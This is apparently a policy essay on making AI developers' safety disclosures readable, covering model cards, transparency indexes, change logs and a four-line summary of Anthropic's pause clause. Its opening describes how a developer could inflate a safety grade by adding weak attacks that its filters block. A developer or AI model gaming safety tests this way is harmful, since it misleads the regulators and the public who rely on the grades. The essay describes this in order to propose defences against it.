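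An AI developer could improve its grade by choosing easy tests, as a hospital could by choosing healthier patients. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks get past a model's filters, a rate of 3%, and a good grade requires 1% or less. If the developer adds 2,000 weak attacks, all of which the filters block, the rate falls to 30 in 3,000, or 1%, although the filters haven't changed. A grader could prevent this by choosing the attacks itself and keeping them secret until the test.

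In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho recommends publishing the detailed inspection data behind restaurant grades so that intermediaries can examine how well the grading system works and explain the results to consumers. Publishing detailed data from AI safety tests would help in the same way. Most people would read only the summary, but a journalist or a rival developer could discover, for example, that 2,000 of the 3,000 attacks in a test were easy.

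### Proposals for AI developers

The oldest proposal is a common template. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested standard headings in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), including a model's intended uses, test results and ethical considerations. Developers adopted the name, but the documents they now publish for the most capable models vary widely in length and structure. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a narrower standard, STREAM, with a three-page template for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM would help specialists judge whether a test was rigorous, but it is too technical for most other readers.

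The Foundation Model Transparency Index is probably the most thorough trial of a common template. Wan and colleagues gave each indicator a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports in the index's format. Companies developed internal procedures for producing the reports, which they could reuse if a law later required something similar. The reports cover 100 indicators, though, so they are more suitable as raw material for a comparison than as reading for voters.

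A required summary of changes would help readers see when a company weakens its policy. Stelling and colleagues argued for change logs that give reasons. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to include a change log with each framework update, California requires a justification for material changes, and Anthropic keeps a public log voluntarily. None of these requires a company to say whether a change makes the policy looser or stricter. A standard summary could show the old and new wording side by side and say which it is, preferably as judged by someone outside the company. Stelling and colleagues also point out that if a company states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can see when it starts to accept more.

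A one-page comparison in plain language has a precedent in American banking. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* cites a 2006 report that found large benefits from subheadings and standard formats in financial privacy notices. In 2009, federal agencies issued a model form and agreed that banks using it correctly would meet the rules on what a notice must contain. A similar legal benefit might persuade AI developers to use a common page, but no government seems to offer such a benefit.

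Machine-readable filings would let software put every developer's answers side by side. Delaram Golpayegani and colleagues proposed them for documents under the EU's AI Act in *AI Cards* (2024), which pairs a visual summary with a machine-readable version. No regulator appears to require such filings. They would save a lot of work. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, and they still had to check by hand everything their AI agent found.

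Websites have already tried machine-readable disclosure for privacy policies. From 2002, they could publish short codes describing how they used cookies, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer used the codes to decide which cookies to block. *Token Attempt* (2010), by Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues, found errors in the codes of 11,176 out of 33,139 websites, about a third. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid code, which people had recommended for getting around the browser's blocking. A regulator that accepts machine-readable safety filings would need to reject invalid entries and check a sample of filings against what the companies actually do.

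Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers in 2020 that describe some of the algorithms their city governments use. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but it covers uses such as recruitment, not developers' safety frameworks. Readers depend on unofficial collections of frameworks, such as METR's. An official register of every version of each framework would be fairly cheap, since California already makes large developers publish their frameworks.

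### Testing AI documents on readers

Experts think system cards are hard for non-specialists to use. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) asked experts to try several designs, and every expert doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a model card or know how to act on it. Most complained about jargon. The researchers also interviewed analysts without such training, but these analysts used AI models at work, so the general public would probably find the documents even harder.

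*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) tested AI labels that resembled the energy ratings on appliances and the Nutri-Score on food. The researchers concluded that the labels were valuable because they were accessible, but that understanding the technical content was still a problem and independent certification was essential. Participants' approval of the labels may be inflated, because the researchers presented their own labels and recruited through social media, which probably attracted people already interested in AI labels.

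Mistakes could quickly undo that approval. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied labels that mark images as AI-generated. In one group, two of every six images had the wrong label or lacked one they should have had. Participants initially found the labels useful, but the researchers concluded that people lose trust in them after seeing errors. Some participants said even rare errors would be enough to lose their trust. Safety is harder to verify than an image's origin, so readers of a safety label would take longer to find an error and might trust the label for too long.

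These studies measured understanding, opinions and trust. None seems to have tested whether members of the public can correctly compare two leading developers' safety policies.

### A pause clause in four lines

The table presents the pause clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a four-line entry, in a format that could be the same for every developer.

| Line | Standard entry | What it leaves out |
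|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model could automate AI research, and Anthropic is either well ahead or has only careful rivals | How Anthropic defines each condition, and how strong the evidence must be |
| Action | Delays development and release | When the delay ends, which depends on whether Anthropic is ahead or matching its rivals |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | When the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report |
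| Exception | No promise if a close rival has weak safeguards | Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" a pause anyway |

The entry is about 40 words long, so a person could read seven of that length in the time the average NameDrop reader spent on the privacy policy. They would learn who decides and that the promise depends on competitors.

The most serious omission is in the trigger, where the entry doesn't show that Anthropic itself judges whether it is "well ahead" and whether its rivals are "careful". Two companies could have identical entries even if one needed much stronger evidence before it would delay. A link from each line to the exact passage would help journalists, but few other readers would click on it.

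Cutting the entry further would make the commitments harder to compare. If the form had only the question "Does the company promise to pause?", Anthropic could truthfully answer yes, and readers would miss the exception. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards without specifying a delay, so its clause would be hard to fit into a yes-or-no answer. Readers could see that difference in the action line of the four-line format.

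A company might also write its policy to look good on the form, for example by promising an immediate halt but setting the trigger so high that no model would ever reach it. A regulator could ask for a fifth line stating whether any model has reached the trigger, but the line would need regular updates and an outside check.

Researchers could test the format by giving some people the original clause and others the four lines. They would describe a situation in which Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research and a close competitor has a similar model with weak filters, then ask whether Anthropic has promised to delay. The correct answer is no. The researchers could compare how many people in each group got it right and how long they took.
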